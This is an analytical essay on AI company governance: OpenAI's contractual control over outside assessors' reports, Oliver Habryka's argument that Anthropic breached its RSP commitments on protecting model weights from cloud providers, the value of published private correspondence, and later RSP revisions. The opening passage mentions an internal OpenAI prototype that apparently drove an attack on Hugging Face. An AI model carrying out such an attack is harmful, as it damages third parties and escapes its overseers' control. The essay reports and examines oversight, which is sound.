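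Control over publication can do more harm. Under the contract excerpts, OpenAI's confidential information includes an assessor's own results from an unreleased model. That rule is reasonable for a product due out next month, but much less so for a model that OpenAI never plans to release, such as the internal prototype that mainly drove the attack on Hugging Face. Some contracts lift confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets, but that is a long time to wait for a warning about an AI model.

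The August investigation handled this better. OpenAI could redact facts, but the authors state at the start of the report that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions except where noted. A company can still withhold a fact under this arrangement, but it can't easily hide that the fact is important. The statement depends on the authors' judgment and their freedom to write it. It also covers only information they saw, so if OpenAI had withheld a set of logs from them entirely, the statement would not have revealed it.

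This makes the choice of scope the hardest problem to fix. An assessor can object to a redaction, but it has little standing to object that the scope it agreed to left out a question. METR and Redwood did well to list what they had left out, so that readers would not mistake a study of the agents for a study of OpenAI's management. A company that wanted a fuller check could let the assessor add questions as evidence came in, and invite it back a few months later to test the fixes. Keeping the same employee as the assessor's contact would also help. By 1 October, about five weeks after the report came out, OpenAI had fired Korbak, its technical contact for METR.

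## Was Anthropic breaking its own security policy?

METR could judge Anthropic's risk report because the company let it read material the public could not see, but outsiders can criticise a published policy without such access. In November 2025 Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, published the best-known criticism of this kind, *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (Habryka, 2025), after sending it privately to an Anthropic employee. He argued that Anthropic had promised to protect its model weights from corporate spies but kept them in the data centres of companies that could spy on it.

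Habryka cared about whether the RSP meant anything. If Anthropic could miss a written commitment without anyone noticing, he thought outsiders should rely less on such policies and more on other ways to govern AI companies. He did not allege that anyone had stolen the weights, and he did not think Anthropic's choice was especially reckless.

### The wording in force in November 2025

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's RSP, which took effect in May 2025, contained the ASL-3 Security Standard. This standard required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers’ attempts at stealing model weights". If Anthropic could not show this, it had promised to restrict deployment and further scaling, unless it found interim measures that gave the same assurance.

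Anthropic first applied the standard to Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, according to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). It could no longer rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make, for example, a biological weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

The policy listed the attackers that Anthropic meant to stop and those it did not.

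| In scope | Out of scope |
|---|---|
| Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime and terrorist groups | State programmes that specifically target Anthropic |
| "corporate espionage teams" | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build new attacks from unknown flaws |
| "internal employees" who pose only a "basic" insider risk | "Sophisticated" insiders, and insiders working for a state |
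| State programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | |

A footnote defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to the systems that run or handle the weights, or who can request temporary access. All other insiders are basic. The labels don't depend on skill, so a junior engineer who can reach those systems counts as sophisticated.

Anthropic also had to document how its models would meet the standard "even if they are deployed in a third-party partner’s environment", so the promise still applied when a partner hosted the weights.

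### The argument in four steps

Habryka's case runs as follows:

1. The weights of Claude models that need ASL-3 protection sit in ordinary data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft.
2. A senior executive at one of these companies could give its corporate espionage team practically unlimited physical access to the machines.
3. Physical access makes a machine very hard to protect, so a competent team could obtain the weights.
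4. Anthropic promised protection against corporate espionage teams and made no exception for the companies that host its models, so it was probably not keeping its promise.

The conclusion depends on all four steps. If a reader gives them probabilities of 95, 90, 80 and 75 per cent, each assuming the earlier steps are true, the chance that all four are true is about 51 per cent, which only just justifies the "probably" in Habryka's title.

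The replies to the post mixed three questions: what the policy said, whether Anthropic's security was good enough, and whether a cloud company would ever attempt the theft. Anthropic might have violated the wording of its policy while still protecting its models sensibly, or followed the wording and left a serious gap.

### Where the weights are and who can reach them

Habryka inferred where the weights were stored from where customers could use Claude. Amazon and Google offered it in many of their cloud regions, and Microsoft's offer was announced on the day he published. This is good evidence that copies of the weights exist in several places, though perhaps not in every region listed, because a cloud company can accept a request in one region and process it in another. For his argument to hold, the weights need to be in at least one suitable data centre. Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy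 chief information security officer, did not dispute the point in his reply and said he could not discuss specific partnerships.

Habryka added in a postscript that Microsoft's data centres were generally known to be less secure than Amazon's or Google's, so less capable attackers might now be able to reach the weights. He gave no evidence and said he was not confident of this. If true, it would have been the more serious charge, because the policy plainly covered ordinary criminal hackers and Anthropic could not have defended itself with an argument about insiders.

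Data centre providers control their own buildings, and Habryka thought it unlikely that Anthropic had its own cameras or entry records that a provider could not alter. But even an ordinary data centre may have stricter rules for some customers than for others. Anthropic wrote in May 2025 that its partners had to match its own controls, including audit logs, protection against insiders and approval for access to model deployments.

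Such rules make it hard for a technician to act alone. They may do less against an executive who can change them or order staff to ignore them. In the same document, Anthropic listed attacks on cloud providers among the attack routes but did not mention a provider as the attacker.

### How much protection is possible

A company can encrypt weights while storing or sending them, but a machine needs them in readable form to run the model. In June 2025, computing on data that stays encrypted throughout was not yet practical at this scale, according to *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic that Habryka cites.

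The paper describes a partial remedy called confidential computing. The hardware seals off part of the machine so that even its operating system cannot read what is inside. The sealed part must prove which code it is running before it receives the keys to the weights. If this worked perfectly, a developer would not need to trust the company that owned the building.

Habryka thought that most of the paper's measures were not yet standard practice, and he read the paper as a hint that Anthropic's data centres lacked some of them. He could have cited a more direct statement in *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines*, Anthropic's announcement of the paper. There, the company said that the techniques for sharing encrypted memory with AI chips were not well established and that, until this changed, it would "rely on our compute providers" for the data centres' physical security.

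This is the best public evidence for Habryka's case. If Anthropic relied on a provider to guard the machines, it could not also rely on physical security to protect it from that provider. But the statement does not prove that a provider could have taken the weights in November. Anthropic may have changed its arrangements by then, and providers have defences of their own. Pattern Labs and Anthropic say that Amazon has designed one of its systems to shut out its own operators entirely, and that a third party has checked it. They add that outsiders find such controls hard to verify. Even if a control stops every individual operator, the leaders of the company that built it might be able to change it.

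RAND's security levels help show how demanding Habryka's reading is. RAND recommends confidential computing with protection against physical attacks for models that need SL4 or SL5, but the attackers in scope for ASL-3 look more like those of SL3. Anthropic may have promised more than it meant to, which fits Habryka's view that its security commitments had always been unrealistically ambitious, or Habryka may be reading the promise too literally.

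Clinton replied publicly that Anthropic extended ASL-3 protections to all its deployment and cloud environments and had made no exceptions for the ones Habryka named. Habryka then asked whether this meant no provider could extract the weights, even with a senior executive's support. By Habryka's account, Clinton answered briefly that the May 2025 policy update, which excluded sophisticated insiders, dealt with the concern. He also made some short comments off the record.

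Clinton's two answers are compatible, but together they are much less reassuring than the public one alone. Anthropic could apply the same standard in every data centre and still have no adequate defence against this attack in any of them, if the standard did not cover it.

### Who counts as an insider?

Holden Karnofsky, another Anthropic employee, also replied that the threat was out of scope. The dispute then turned to the meaning of "insider". Habryka took it to mean someone who worked for Anthropic, or at most a contractor, while Karnofsky thought it naturally included people with authorised access at partner companies. Karnofsky found support for his reading on the website of CISA, the US cybersecurity agency. He also argued that people with authorised access are hard to defend against for similar reasons wherever they work, and that a company has its own reasons to limit how many people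 have such access and to vet them.

General usage among security specialists is probably on Karnofsky's side. But the question is what Anthropic meant in this policy, and here Habryka has better evidence:

- Anthropic attached its footnote on insider risk to the words "internal employees".
- When it explained why it excluded sophisticated insiders, it referred to "the relatively small number of employees" who might be capable of theft.
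- In the part of the policy on the lower ASL-2 standard, it put its insider risk programme under "Workforce" and dealt with vendors separately, under "Supply chain".
- When Anthropic listed the attackers in scope in its May 2025 report, it wrote "basic insiders" where the policy had "internal employees", as if the two meant the same.

Some evidence supports Karnofsky too. The same report required partners to have "insider threat protections", so Anthropic was already using the word "insider" in connection with other companies' staff. And if Anthropic did not promise to stop its own employees who could reach the weights, it would be a little strange to promise full protection against Amazon employees with the same access.

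Habryka also said he had discussed the question with roughly five to fifteen people, and that Claude and Gemini agreed with him. This adds little support, because he chose the people and wrote at least some of the questions, and the models read the same text anyone can read. The discussion also brought up RAND's report on model weights. One passage in it could be read as counting outsiders as insiders, but the report almost always mentioned only employees.

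#### Access to systems or to weights

Even if a partner's staff can be insiders, whether they are depends on what they can access. Anthropic's footnote mentions access to "systems that process model weights". Habryka pointed out that data-centre executives have such access, since they can more or less walk up to the machines. He estimated that a definition covering such people would make 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders, whereas he and the people he had asked expected 50 to 100.

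Karnofsky did not accept the larger figure. He did not think thousands of people at partner companies had authorised access to the weights, and he expected Anthropic's own staff to outnumber outsiders in the group. He had assumed that people counted only if they had authorised access to the weights. Even after asking around, he was not sure why Anthropic had worded the footnote differently.

This brought the number down but weakened the defence. If only authorised access to the weights counts, a cloud executive without it is not a sophisticated insider, so the exclusion doesn't apply and Anthropic must still protect against that executive's espionage team. Karnofsky guessed, without confidence, that people without authorised access would find it quite difficult to take the weights. He later wrote that Anthropic seemed to him highly protected against them, but that he did not know all the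 details of how it had vetted its partners' controls.

| Meaning of "sophisticated insider" | Does the exclusion cover a cloud executive? | What this means for Habryka's argument |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic staff with access to the systems, as Habryka reads it | No | It succeeds if the provider could take the weights |
| Anyone with access to the systems, including at partners | Yes | It fails |
| Anyone with authorised access to the weights, including at partners, as Karnofsky meant it | Only if the executive has that authorisation | It succeeds if an executive without authorisation could take the weights |

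The size of the group also matters for security. If each person in it had a hypothetical 1 in 10,000 chance of trying to steal the weights in a given year, the chance that at least one would try is below 1 per cent for a group of 75 and about 22 per cent for a group of 2,500. Anthropic justified the exclusion partly by saying that few employees could carry out a theft, but that justification does not apply to a group of thousands.

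Anthropic's description of its own controls may show what its policy meant by sophisticated insiders. Any employee who needed the weights had to give a justification and get a second person's approval, and the permission expired after a limited time. The footnote about people who "can request time-limited access" closely matches this system. If the wording came from there, sophisticated insiders were Anthropic employees who could ask for the weights. Habryka would then be right about whose staff counted, Karnofsky would be right about which access mattered, and a cloud executive would not be an insider of either kind.

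#### Another possible defence

In their replies, neither Clinton nor Karnofsky relied on the policy's exception for about ten non-state groups with state-level resources. That exception might have been a better defense for Anthropic than the argument about insiders. Google has great resources, and its Project Zero team routinely looks for unknown flaws. Anthropic justified the exception by saying that a stolen model would not meaningfully increase such groups' ability to do harm. That is plausible for a company like Google, which already trains comparable models.

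Habryka had considered this exception and rejected it for two reasons. A company that owns the building would not need unknown flaws to attack, and if Amazon and Google belong on the list, so many other organisations do too that it could not be kept to about ten. His point about the length of the list is decent, but the one about unknown flaws is weaker because Anthropic defined these groups by what they are capable of, whatever method they might choose. Under this reading, the promise would still cover corporate espionage teams at less powerful companies.

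Habryka probably has the better reading of "insider", but the exception for powerful groups makes it less certain that Anthropic broke the policy's wording. He was about 75 per cent confident that a neutral third party would agree with his interpretation, and offered to bet on it. Karnofsky remained unconvinced, though not confident in his own view. Because the policy is public, a neutral reader could largely settle the question without knowing anything about Anthropic's defences.

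Habryka suggested that Anthropic add an explicit exception for major cloud providers, replace the word "insider", or at least define it clearly. Karnofsky said he would push for the next version to clarify or revise the wording. He also concluded the policy was probably too detailed, because Anthropic could not be confident in advance which specific measures would reduce risk the most. Cutting detail would give outsiders less to check, even if a clearer definition made this promise easier to check.

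### Would a cloud company try it?

Karnofsky doubted that Amazon, Google or Microsoft had executive-approved teams whose job was to steal from partners. He also thought executives were unlikely to agree to such a theft unless AI became far more capable. Habryka thought there was about a 50 per cent chance that at least one of the three companies had a team capable of such a theft, and about a 6 per cent chance that any of them would consider an attempt worth the risk within the next year. He said a theft would be a very big deal but not unprecedented, and compared it to Volkswagen's emissions scandal.

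These figures are one person's guesses. No such attempt appears to have become public in the following year, but that is weak evidence either way, since Habryka thought there was a 94 per cent chance that none of the companies would find an attempt worthwhile. A successful theft might also have stayed secret.

The incentives mostly support Karnofsky's position. Suppose that stolen weights would be worth $50 billion to a cloud company and that getting caught would cost it $500 billion in lost customers, lawsuits and market value. Theft would pay only if the chance of getting caught was below 10 per cent. It would be difficult to keep the chance that low, because an executive would need help. If six employees had to take part and each had an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing or reporting the plan, the chance that all six would go along with it would be only about a quarter. Potential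 whistleblowers at the cloud provider would therefore help protect Anthropic, although Anthropic doesn't control them.

A reasonable person could put the chance well below 6 per cent, although executives sometimes take risks this foolish, as the Volkswagen case shows, and the value of the weights could rise quickly. Nobody outside these companies has much evidence either way, and insiders who might know probably wouldn't say.

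Habryka's main charge doesn't depend on how likely Anthropic's cloud partners were to steal from it. Anthropic had listed the kinds of attackers it would stop, without limiting the promise to those likely to try. It could have excluded its cloud partners as unlikely thieves. Habryka himself thought it would be fine for Anthropic not to defend against major American competitors, as long as the policy made this clear.

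### Was the protection good enough?

Whether Anthropic was breaking its policy depends partly on the harm it was trying to prevent. For models at this level, Karnofsky was mainly worried about individuals or small groups of terrorists. He thought keeping out most opportunistic attackers was enough, and that theft by a cloud partner would not increase the risk much. Anthropic said in the policy that the weapons threats it had in mind involved large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

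This is a good reason not to worry much about a cloud executive who steals Claude for commercial use. Microsoft is unlikely to give the model to terrorists. The argument is a less complete answer to the risk that a stolen copy would spread, because a company that secretly took the weights would have to store them somewhere, perhaps with less protection than Anthropic required. Karnofsky accepted that theft by a partner could matter more once models became more capable. A rival technology company would also have much more use than a terrorist group for a model that could speed up AI research.

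Excluding insiders may weaken protection against attackers still in scope. A criminal does not need to recruit an employee if they can take over the employee's account, as the Hacktron researchers did at OpenAI. Each additional person with access to the weights adds another account to attack. Anthropic's two-person rule reduces this risk, because one compromised account should not be enough to get the weights. Anthropic required its partners to have equivalent controls, but has not published evidence of how well they work.

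Habryka said he did not know whether good security at Anthropic was good or bad for the world. One argument in the discussion was that companies might race less hard if rivals could steal the result of an expensive training run. Weak security might also let other actors examine a dangerous model that a company had built in secret. But a thief who could examine the model could also use it, and the discussion included an admission that theft was a terrible form of auditing.

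Public evidence is least able to settle whether the protection was adequate in November 2025. An outsider would need to know who held the decryption keys, what the contracts required of each provider, and whether anyone had tested those requirements against a provider's own senior staff. Anthropic had good reason not to publish most of this.

Anthropic could still have told the public more without helping an attacker. An independent assessor with access to the contracts and technical designs could have said in one sentence whether a provider's leaders could obtain the weights without Anthropic's cooperation. If they could, Anthropic might reasonably have kept that finding private until it had fixed the problem, but it could also have narrowed its promise in the meantime.

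The annual outside review Anthropic had promised would probably not have answered this question, because Anthropic specified that it would cover "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A reviewer could therefore confirm that Anthropic had documented its partners' security without judging whether a partner could take the weights.

Anthropic's own security staff could have judged Habryka's claim much better than he could. An employee who agreed with him could have reported a possible breach inside the company. SB 53, which now protects some staff who report such a breach to California's attorney general, was not yet in force when Habryka published his post.

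## What can published private correspondence prove?

Habryka's post about Anthropic began as a private message, and he later summarised an email from the company without quoting it. Private writing also lies behind much of the evidence about OpenAI, including the two employees' emails about the monitoring of tests. Readers of such material have to judge who selected it and how much is missing. It usually comes out in one of four ways:

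- A critic publishes his own message to a company.
- A critic paraphrases the company's private reply.
- Reporters describe internal emails or chats that they have seen.
- A court releases private documents during a lawsuit.

### How Habryka's message became a post

The argument was public before Habryka sent it privately. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks AI companies' safety promises, commented on it more than two months before Habryka published his post in November 2025. Habryka sent roughly the same text to an Anthropic employee one to two months before publishing.

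Habryka explains in *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* why he published his message when he did. Anthropic had just announced that Microsoft would host Claude, and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, had expressed concern about the security of Microsoft's data centres. This prompted Habryka to tidy up the message and publish it the same day. He also thought that Anthropic had been weakening its protection against outside attackers for the previous few months, which made the matter more urgent. In the comments, he added that he wanted his long-standing doubts about the RSP to become common knowledge.

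Habryka has not published the original message, named the employee who received it, or said whether that person replied or passed it on. The history therefore shows that someone at Anthropic had the argument for at least a month, but not that the security team considered and rejected it.

A critic's own message is easy to authenticate, because the critic wrote it. It is good evidence of what he believed and roughly when he told the company. It doesn't make his claims about the company any more likely to be true. Habryka, for example, had no inside knowledge of Anthropic's data centres.

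The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 also published their letter, but they were describing events they had taken part in. Korbak and colleagues addressed it to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, Safety Advisory Group and Mission Advisory Council. Members of those bodies can no longer say they weren't told about the alleged fear among staff. But the researchers wrote with public readers in mind, so the letter is probably more careful than a private complaint would have been.

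### A company's reply in its critic's words

Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, created a forum account just to answer Habryka's post. He said he might not respond there again and invited further questions by email. Habryka posted his next question publicly, said he was also emailing it, and promised an update if Clinton sent "something I can share". Both men therefore knew that part of the reply might become public.

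Habryka summarised Clinton's emailed reply in one sentence and has not repeated the off-the-record remarks. The reply relied on the May 2025 policy update. The summary is probably accurate, because Karnofsky made the same argument under his own name. Clinton does not seem to have objected to it either, but this is weak evidence because he had said not to expect him back.

Habryka then gave his "best interpretation" of Anthropic's position. He thought the company treated cloud providers' staff as insiders and their executives as sophisticated insiders, whom the policy excluded. Karnofsky later wrote that he counted among the attackers Anthropic had promised to stop any partners' employees who had physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights. A journalist who had reported Habryka's interpretation as Anthropic's policy would have presented a view that at least one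 Anthropic employee rejected.

Habryka said he based his interpretation on Clinton's reply and Karnofsky's comment, but readers cannot tell whether the off-the-record remarks also influenced him.

Habryka used even weaker evidence in the discussion before his post. He reported hearing from one or two Anthropic employees, and said that nobody's reaction suggested they thought the company could withstand senior people at its cloud providers. To his credit, he added that these employees were not up to date and did not want to commit themselves. Readers can conclude very little from this evidence because it is one person's impression of how unnamed people reacted.

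### Emails and chats that reporters have seen

When a reporter describes internal messages, as The New York Times did with the OpenAI emails, readers rely on the reporter to have checked that the messages are real and to have quoted them fairly. A newspaper has a reputation to lose and normally asks the company for comment, so its account deserves more trust than an anonymous post with the same content. But readers still see only the sentences the newspaper selected.

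Some of these accounts can be partly checked because the messages concern a public document. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) draws on internal messages from Slack, the workplace chat service. The account begins on 1 June 2026, when OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed staff a preview of a blog post about the company's political activity. In the post, which is public, OpenAI denied donating to any super PAC, a type of American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums. It acknowledged that its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had supported one called Leading the Future.

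Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* puts the couple's donations at $25 million and reports that one of the super PAC's operatives had described OpenAI as a "corporate funder" with "a say". Super PACs must disclose their donors, so a reader can check whether OpenAI gave money in its own name, but the filings would not show whether it had influence. The operative may have known about such influence, or may have exaggerated a connection with a famous company.

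One employee was the source for Transformer's account of a tense staff meeting in May, at which employees pressed OpenAI to clarify its relationship with the super PAC. Slack messages are better evidence of what people said, because they preserve the words, but not necessarily of what people meant, since colleagues who chat every day leave a lot out.

### Documents that come out in court

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI who now has his own AI company, sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman for abandoning a shared plan to keep OpenAI a nonprofit. Musk's lawyers obtained Brockman's private journal through discovery, the process in American lawsuits that lets each side demand relevant documents from the other. A journal isn't strictly correspondence, but it raises the same problems more acutely because Brockman wasn't writing to anyone.

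In September 2017, Brockman wrote, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?", according to Fortune (2026). That November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that he "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit" if things were different three months later. The Next Web reports that he used the words "a lie" about that commitment. This could be read as an admission that he had just deceived Musk, or as a warning to himself against making a promise he could not be sure of keeping.

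Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted the journal in January 2026 when she refused OpenAI's request to end the case before trial. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog about AI lawsuits, reports that she thought the entries could be read in several ways, one of which supported Musk's claim of fraud. At that stage a judge decides only whether a reasonable jury could find for the party opposing the request, in this case Musk, and gives that party the benefit of the doubt. So the ruling did not decide whether Brockman had lied, although a news reader could easily have thought it did.

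OpenAI replied publicly the same month in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), accusing Musk of cherry-picking and printing longer extracts. It also compared his filing with a longer record of his remarks in 2017. According to the filing, Musk wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially philanthropic", but in the longer passage he discussed changing it to a for-profit form. The complaint about that summary is fair, but OpenAI also chose which extracts to print.

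The trial tested the evidence far more thoroughly than any newspaper could, with three weeks of hearings and hundreds of exhibits. Even so, Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no "smoking-gun document" after the first two weeks of testimony. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the jury took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. It therefore never had to decide what Brockman's entries meant. Musk said he would appeal.

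Court documents have an advantage over leaks because the other side can challenge their authenticity and question the writer under oath. But a court gives documents to a party more readily than to the public. Brockman's full journal remained under seal in January even though the judge had quoted from it. In October 2026, a judge in Apple's trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI gave Apple, though not necessarily the public, access to testimony from OpenAI employees and some related documents, as AppleInsider's *Apple will get access to select OpenAI documents, judge rules* (2026) reports.

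### Sorting the claims in the Anthropic exchange

A reader can assess a mixed exchange by checking the basis for each claim. The table lists the basis for the main claims by Habryka, Clinton and Karnofsky.

| Rests on | Claim | What a reader can do |
|---|---|---|
| Public record | Anthropic promised protection against "corporate espionage teams" | Read version 2.2 of the policy |
| Public record | Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders and defined them by their access to systems | Read the footnote |
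| Public record | Amazon and Google offered Claude in many cloud regions | Look up the regions, which suggest but do not prove where the weights are |
| Public record | Anthropic wanted stronger hardware protection than data centres normally had | Read its paper on confidential computing |
| Anthropic's word | ASL-3 protections cover every cloud environment | Decide whether to trust Clinton, who said so publicly |
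| Anthropic's word | The May 2025 update answers the objection | Trust Habryka's summary of the email, then judge the update itself |
| Anthropic's word | Anthropic is highly protected against partners' staff who lack authorised access | Decide how much weight to give Karnofsky, who did not know all the details |
| Habryka's estimate | A competent team with physical access could take the weights | Ask an independent specialist, who would also need to know the set-up |
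| Habryka's estimate | Anthropic probably has no cameras or tamper-proof entry records of its own in the data centres | Very little without the contracts |
| Habryka's estimate | A broad definition makes 2,000 to 3,000 people sophisticated insiders | Very little, because nobody has published a count |
| Habryka's estimate | There is a 6 per cent chance that a cloud company would think theft worth the risk within a year | Treat it as an informed guess |

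Readers could check all four claims from the public record alone. If they ignored the private correspondence, they would lose only one row of the table, Clinton's emailed answer. That answer was still useful because it identified the part of the policy Anthropic relied on, so readers could look up the passage and decide whether it supported the company.

The table also shows that Habryka's case was weakest on the claim that a cloud company's spies could get the weights out, which depended on his own judgment of unpublished defences. The promise and the approximate location of the weights were fairly well documented. Anthropic had described some of its controls in its May 2025 report, but that is also the company's own account. Publishing every email between the two sides might not have settled this, unless an email contained the technical details.

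### What published messages can distort

Selective quotation can make an innocent person look guilty. OpenAI's lawyers complained that Musk's side had picked Brockman's entries from hundreds of pages of reflective writing. Suppose a journal has 400 pages and each page has a 1 per cent chance of containing a sentence that looks bad on its own. The chance of finding at least one such sentence is about 98 per cent, even if the writer did nothing wrong. Brockman's entries are stronger evidence than a stray sentence of that kind, because they concern the disputed promise and he wrote one of them after the meeting in question. A reader would still need everything he wrote on the subject that autumn to judge them fairly.

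Missing context can also change what a message means. An executive's order to go ahead with a test looks reasonable if engineers have just added another monitor, but reckless if they asked for one and did not get it.

People also write informally, and others may later read their words as official policy. In his public comment, Clinton wrote that Anthropic had made no exceptions to its ASL-3 requirements for the cloud companies Habryka named. He added, "Eventually, we will do so for ASL-4+." He almost certainly meant that Anthropic would extend the stricter protections to its cloud partners as well, but read literally, the sentence could mean that it planned to make exceptions at the next level. A lawyer would probably have caught the ambiguity in an official statement, but if staff needed a lawyer for every comment, the company would answer far fewer critics.

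Karnofsky said that judging whether Anthropic met the standard was not his call, and he gave his view only as an impression. Quoting him without these caveats presents one employee's opinion as a company statement.

Sometimes a company cannot answer fully without exposing its defences, so a refusal to give details is weak evidence about its security. Clinton said he could not discuss specific partnerships, and Habryka accepted that he could not expect details. Suppose a company with strong defences would refuse 80 per cent of the time, and one with weak defences 95 per cent of the time. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after a refusal, put the chance of weak defences at only about 54 per cent.

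The most lasting harm may be to later conversations. An employee whose frank email appears on a public forum will probably send a shorter one next time, or none. Critics then lose a source of corrections, and the company loses an early warning about its mistakes. There is little evidence of this in Habryka's case. Clinton's email was brief and partly off the record, but Karnofsky kept answering in public for several rounds. Habryka had also published his own words rather than the employee's, which gave his contacts less reason to avoid him.

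### What the law allows

Under American copyright law, a person who receives a letter owns the paper, but the writer holds the right to publish the text. The same rule applies to emails. Habryka could therefore publish his own message without asking anyone. If Clinton wrote his reply as part of his job, Anthropic probably owns the copyright in it.

Copyright protects wording rather than facts, so Habryka could report what Clinton had told him. A very close paraphrase is riskier. In 1987 a federal appeals court blocked a biography of the novelist J. D. Salinger that quoted and closely paraphrased his unpublished letters. Congress later clarified that quoting unpublished work can still be fair use, the exception that allows some quotation for purposes such as criticism and news reporting. A short quotation from a company's email in an argument about the company's security would have a good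 chance of qualifying.

Confidentiality is usually the bigger obstacle for employees, who have normally signed an agreement. A critic who has signed nothing has far fewer obligations to the company. A notice at the bottom of an email does not usually bind the person who receives it, but a promise of confidentiality can. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not stop a source from suing newspapers that had broken a promise of anonymity. If Habryka agreed to keep Clinton's remarks off the record, he may have had a legal as well as an ethical reason to keep that promise.

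Trade-secret law protects information that is valuable because it is secret and that its owner has taken reasonable steps to protect. A description of how Anthropic guards its decryption keys might qualify. A critic who published it could be liable if he knew, or should have known, that his source had a duty to keep it secret. An email showing only that executives wanted to meet a release date might be embarrassing, but it is much less likely to be a trade secret.

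The press has some further protection. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call about a matter of public concern, because he had played no part in the recording. The Court left open whether the same reasoning covers trade secrets. A newspaper would therefore be safer publishing OpenAI's emails about a release date than a design document attached to them. The employee who supplied either could still lose their job.

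### Why publish, and how to do less harm

A critic who writes only in private depends on the recipient to act. Habryka waited one to two months, and the wording he objected to was still in force. That is a short time to revise a company policy, so the delay doesn't show that Anthropic ignored him. But OpenAI staff had also taken concerns to executives privately, and some staff concluded that speed mattered more to management than their concerns did.

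Anthropic had also published its promise, the RSP, partly so that others could trust the company, and those people had an interest in knowing whether it kept that promise. If Habryka had kept his objection private, Anthropic could have corrected the policy later without anyone learning that the company might have breached it. A private employee conversation merits much less public attention than a policy written for the public.

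Publication can also prompt a public response. Habryka's post drew public replies from two Anthropic employees, and Karnofsky said he would push for clearer wording. Forlini reports that OpenAI answered the fired researchers' letter with a public statement and an internal memo. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI called the dismissals a response to a "breach of trust". The statement had limited value because readers could learn from that phrase how seriously the company viewed the matter, but not what the researchers had done.

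A critic can keep these benefits without publishing everything immediately. Habryka gave Anthropic advance notice, though less than the 90 days that Google's Project Zero normally allows for a software flaw. A flaw in a policy is less dangerous to reveal, so a month may be enough. But Habryka did not say whether he had set a deadline, and a single employee who receives such a notice may not know whom to tell. It would be better to also send the draft to the company's security or press team, with a publication date and a request to correct errors.

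Consent to publish is easiest to settle before the reply arrives. Habryka's promise to share only what he could was a good start, and he might also have sent Clinton the one-sentence summary before posting it, so that Clinton could correct any mistake. Clinton should not have been able to veto the sentence merely because it was embarrassing, since that would give the company the kind of control over publication that OpenAI has over assessors through its contracts. Asking for consent makes less sense for a leaked email that documents serious wrongdoing, because the people it embarrasses would refuse.

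Habryka was right to disclose that off-the-record remarks existed. He could have added whether they changed his conclusion, provided Clinton did not object. METR and Redwood similarly told readers whether OpenAI's redactions mattered to their findings. Reporters with emails they cannot print could also state whether the unpublished parts contain the company's reasons.

Corrections help most when readers see them alongside the original claim. Habryka put a note about Clinton's comment near the top of his post, although he admitted he was not sure what to make of it. Karnofsky's later clarification was deep in the comments, so readers who stopped at the end of the post would have missed it. Habryka still disagreed with Karnofsky and had no duty to withdraw the charge, but he could have told readers at the top that an Anthropic employee disputed it and why.

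## Did criticism change Anthropic's security commitments?

In February 2026, three months after Habryka published his post, Anthropic replaced the policy he had accused it of breaking. The current version contains neither the promise to stop "corporate espionage teams" nor the disputed exception for insiders. Critics may not have prompted the change, because Anthropic staff had been discussing a rewrite since early 2025, and the company had already loosened the policy once, in May 2025.

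### What each version promised

The table draws on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), *Version 3.0* (2026) and *Version 3.4* (2026). Version 3.4 includes a log of changes since 2023.

| Version | Promise about stolen weights | If Anthropic fell short |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | For ASL-3 models, make theft unlikely for non-state attackers and expensive for states | "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" |
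| 2.0, October 2024 | An overall standard instead of a list of controls; the only insiders it excludes are "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" | No training or deployment "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards" |
| 2.2, May 2025 | The same standard, but it now excludes all "sophisticated insiders" and all state-compromised ones | No training or deployment of models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to "keep risks below acceptable levels" |
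| 3.0, February 2026 | Keep the existing ASL-3 protections; RAND's SL4 becomes a recommendation to the whole industry | No general pledge to pause |
| 3.4, July 2026, still in force in December | "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections"; SL4 remains a recommendation | Delay "as needed" in two situations that depend on competitors |

GovAI stresses that version 3.0 did not lower any of the protections Anthropic already had. Anthropic mostly withdrew promises about future models. The May 2025 change, by contrast, affected a model that the company was about to release.

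### The change before Claude Opus 4

Anthropic narrowed the ASL-3 Security Standard on 14 May 2025, a change it called "a minor revision" to a footnote. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied the standard. The day after the release, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research objected that the company had quietly weakened the standard at the last minute so that it could meet it.

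The new footnote excluded any employee with access to systems that process the weights, and Greenblatt pointed out that outsiders did not know how many people that was. If it was a large share of the technical staff, he doubted that Anthropic could still stop organised criminals, who often get in by taking over an employee's account. He also thought the change gave internal critics less to report. A security-minded employee can judge her company's defences fairly easily by asking how she would steal the weights herself. Once Anthropic no longer promised to stop her, finding an easy way to do it would not show that the company was breaking its policy.

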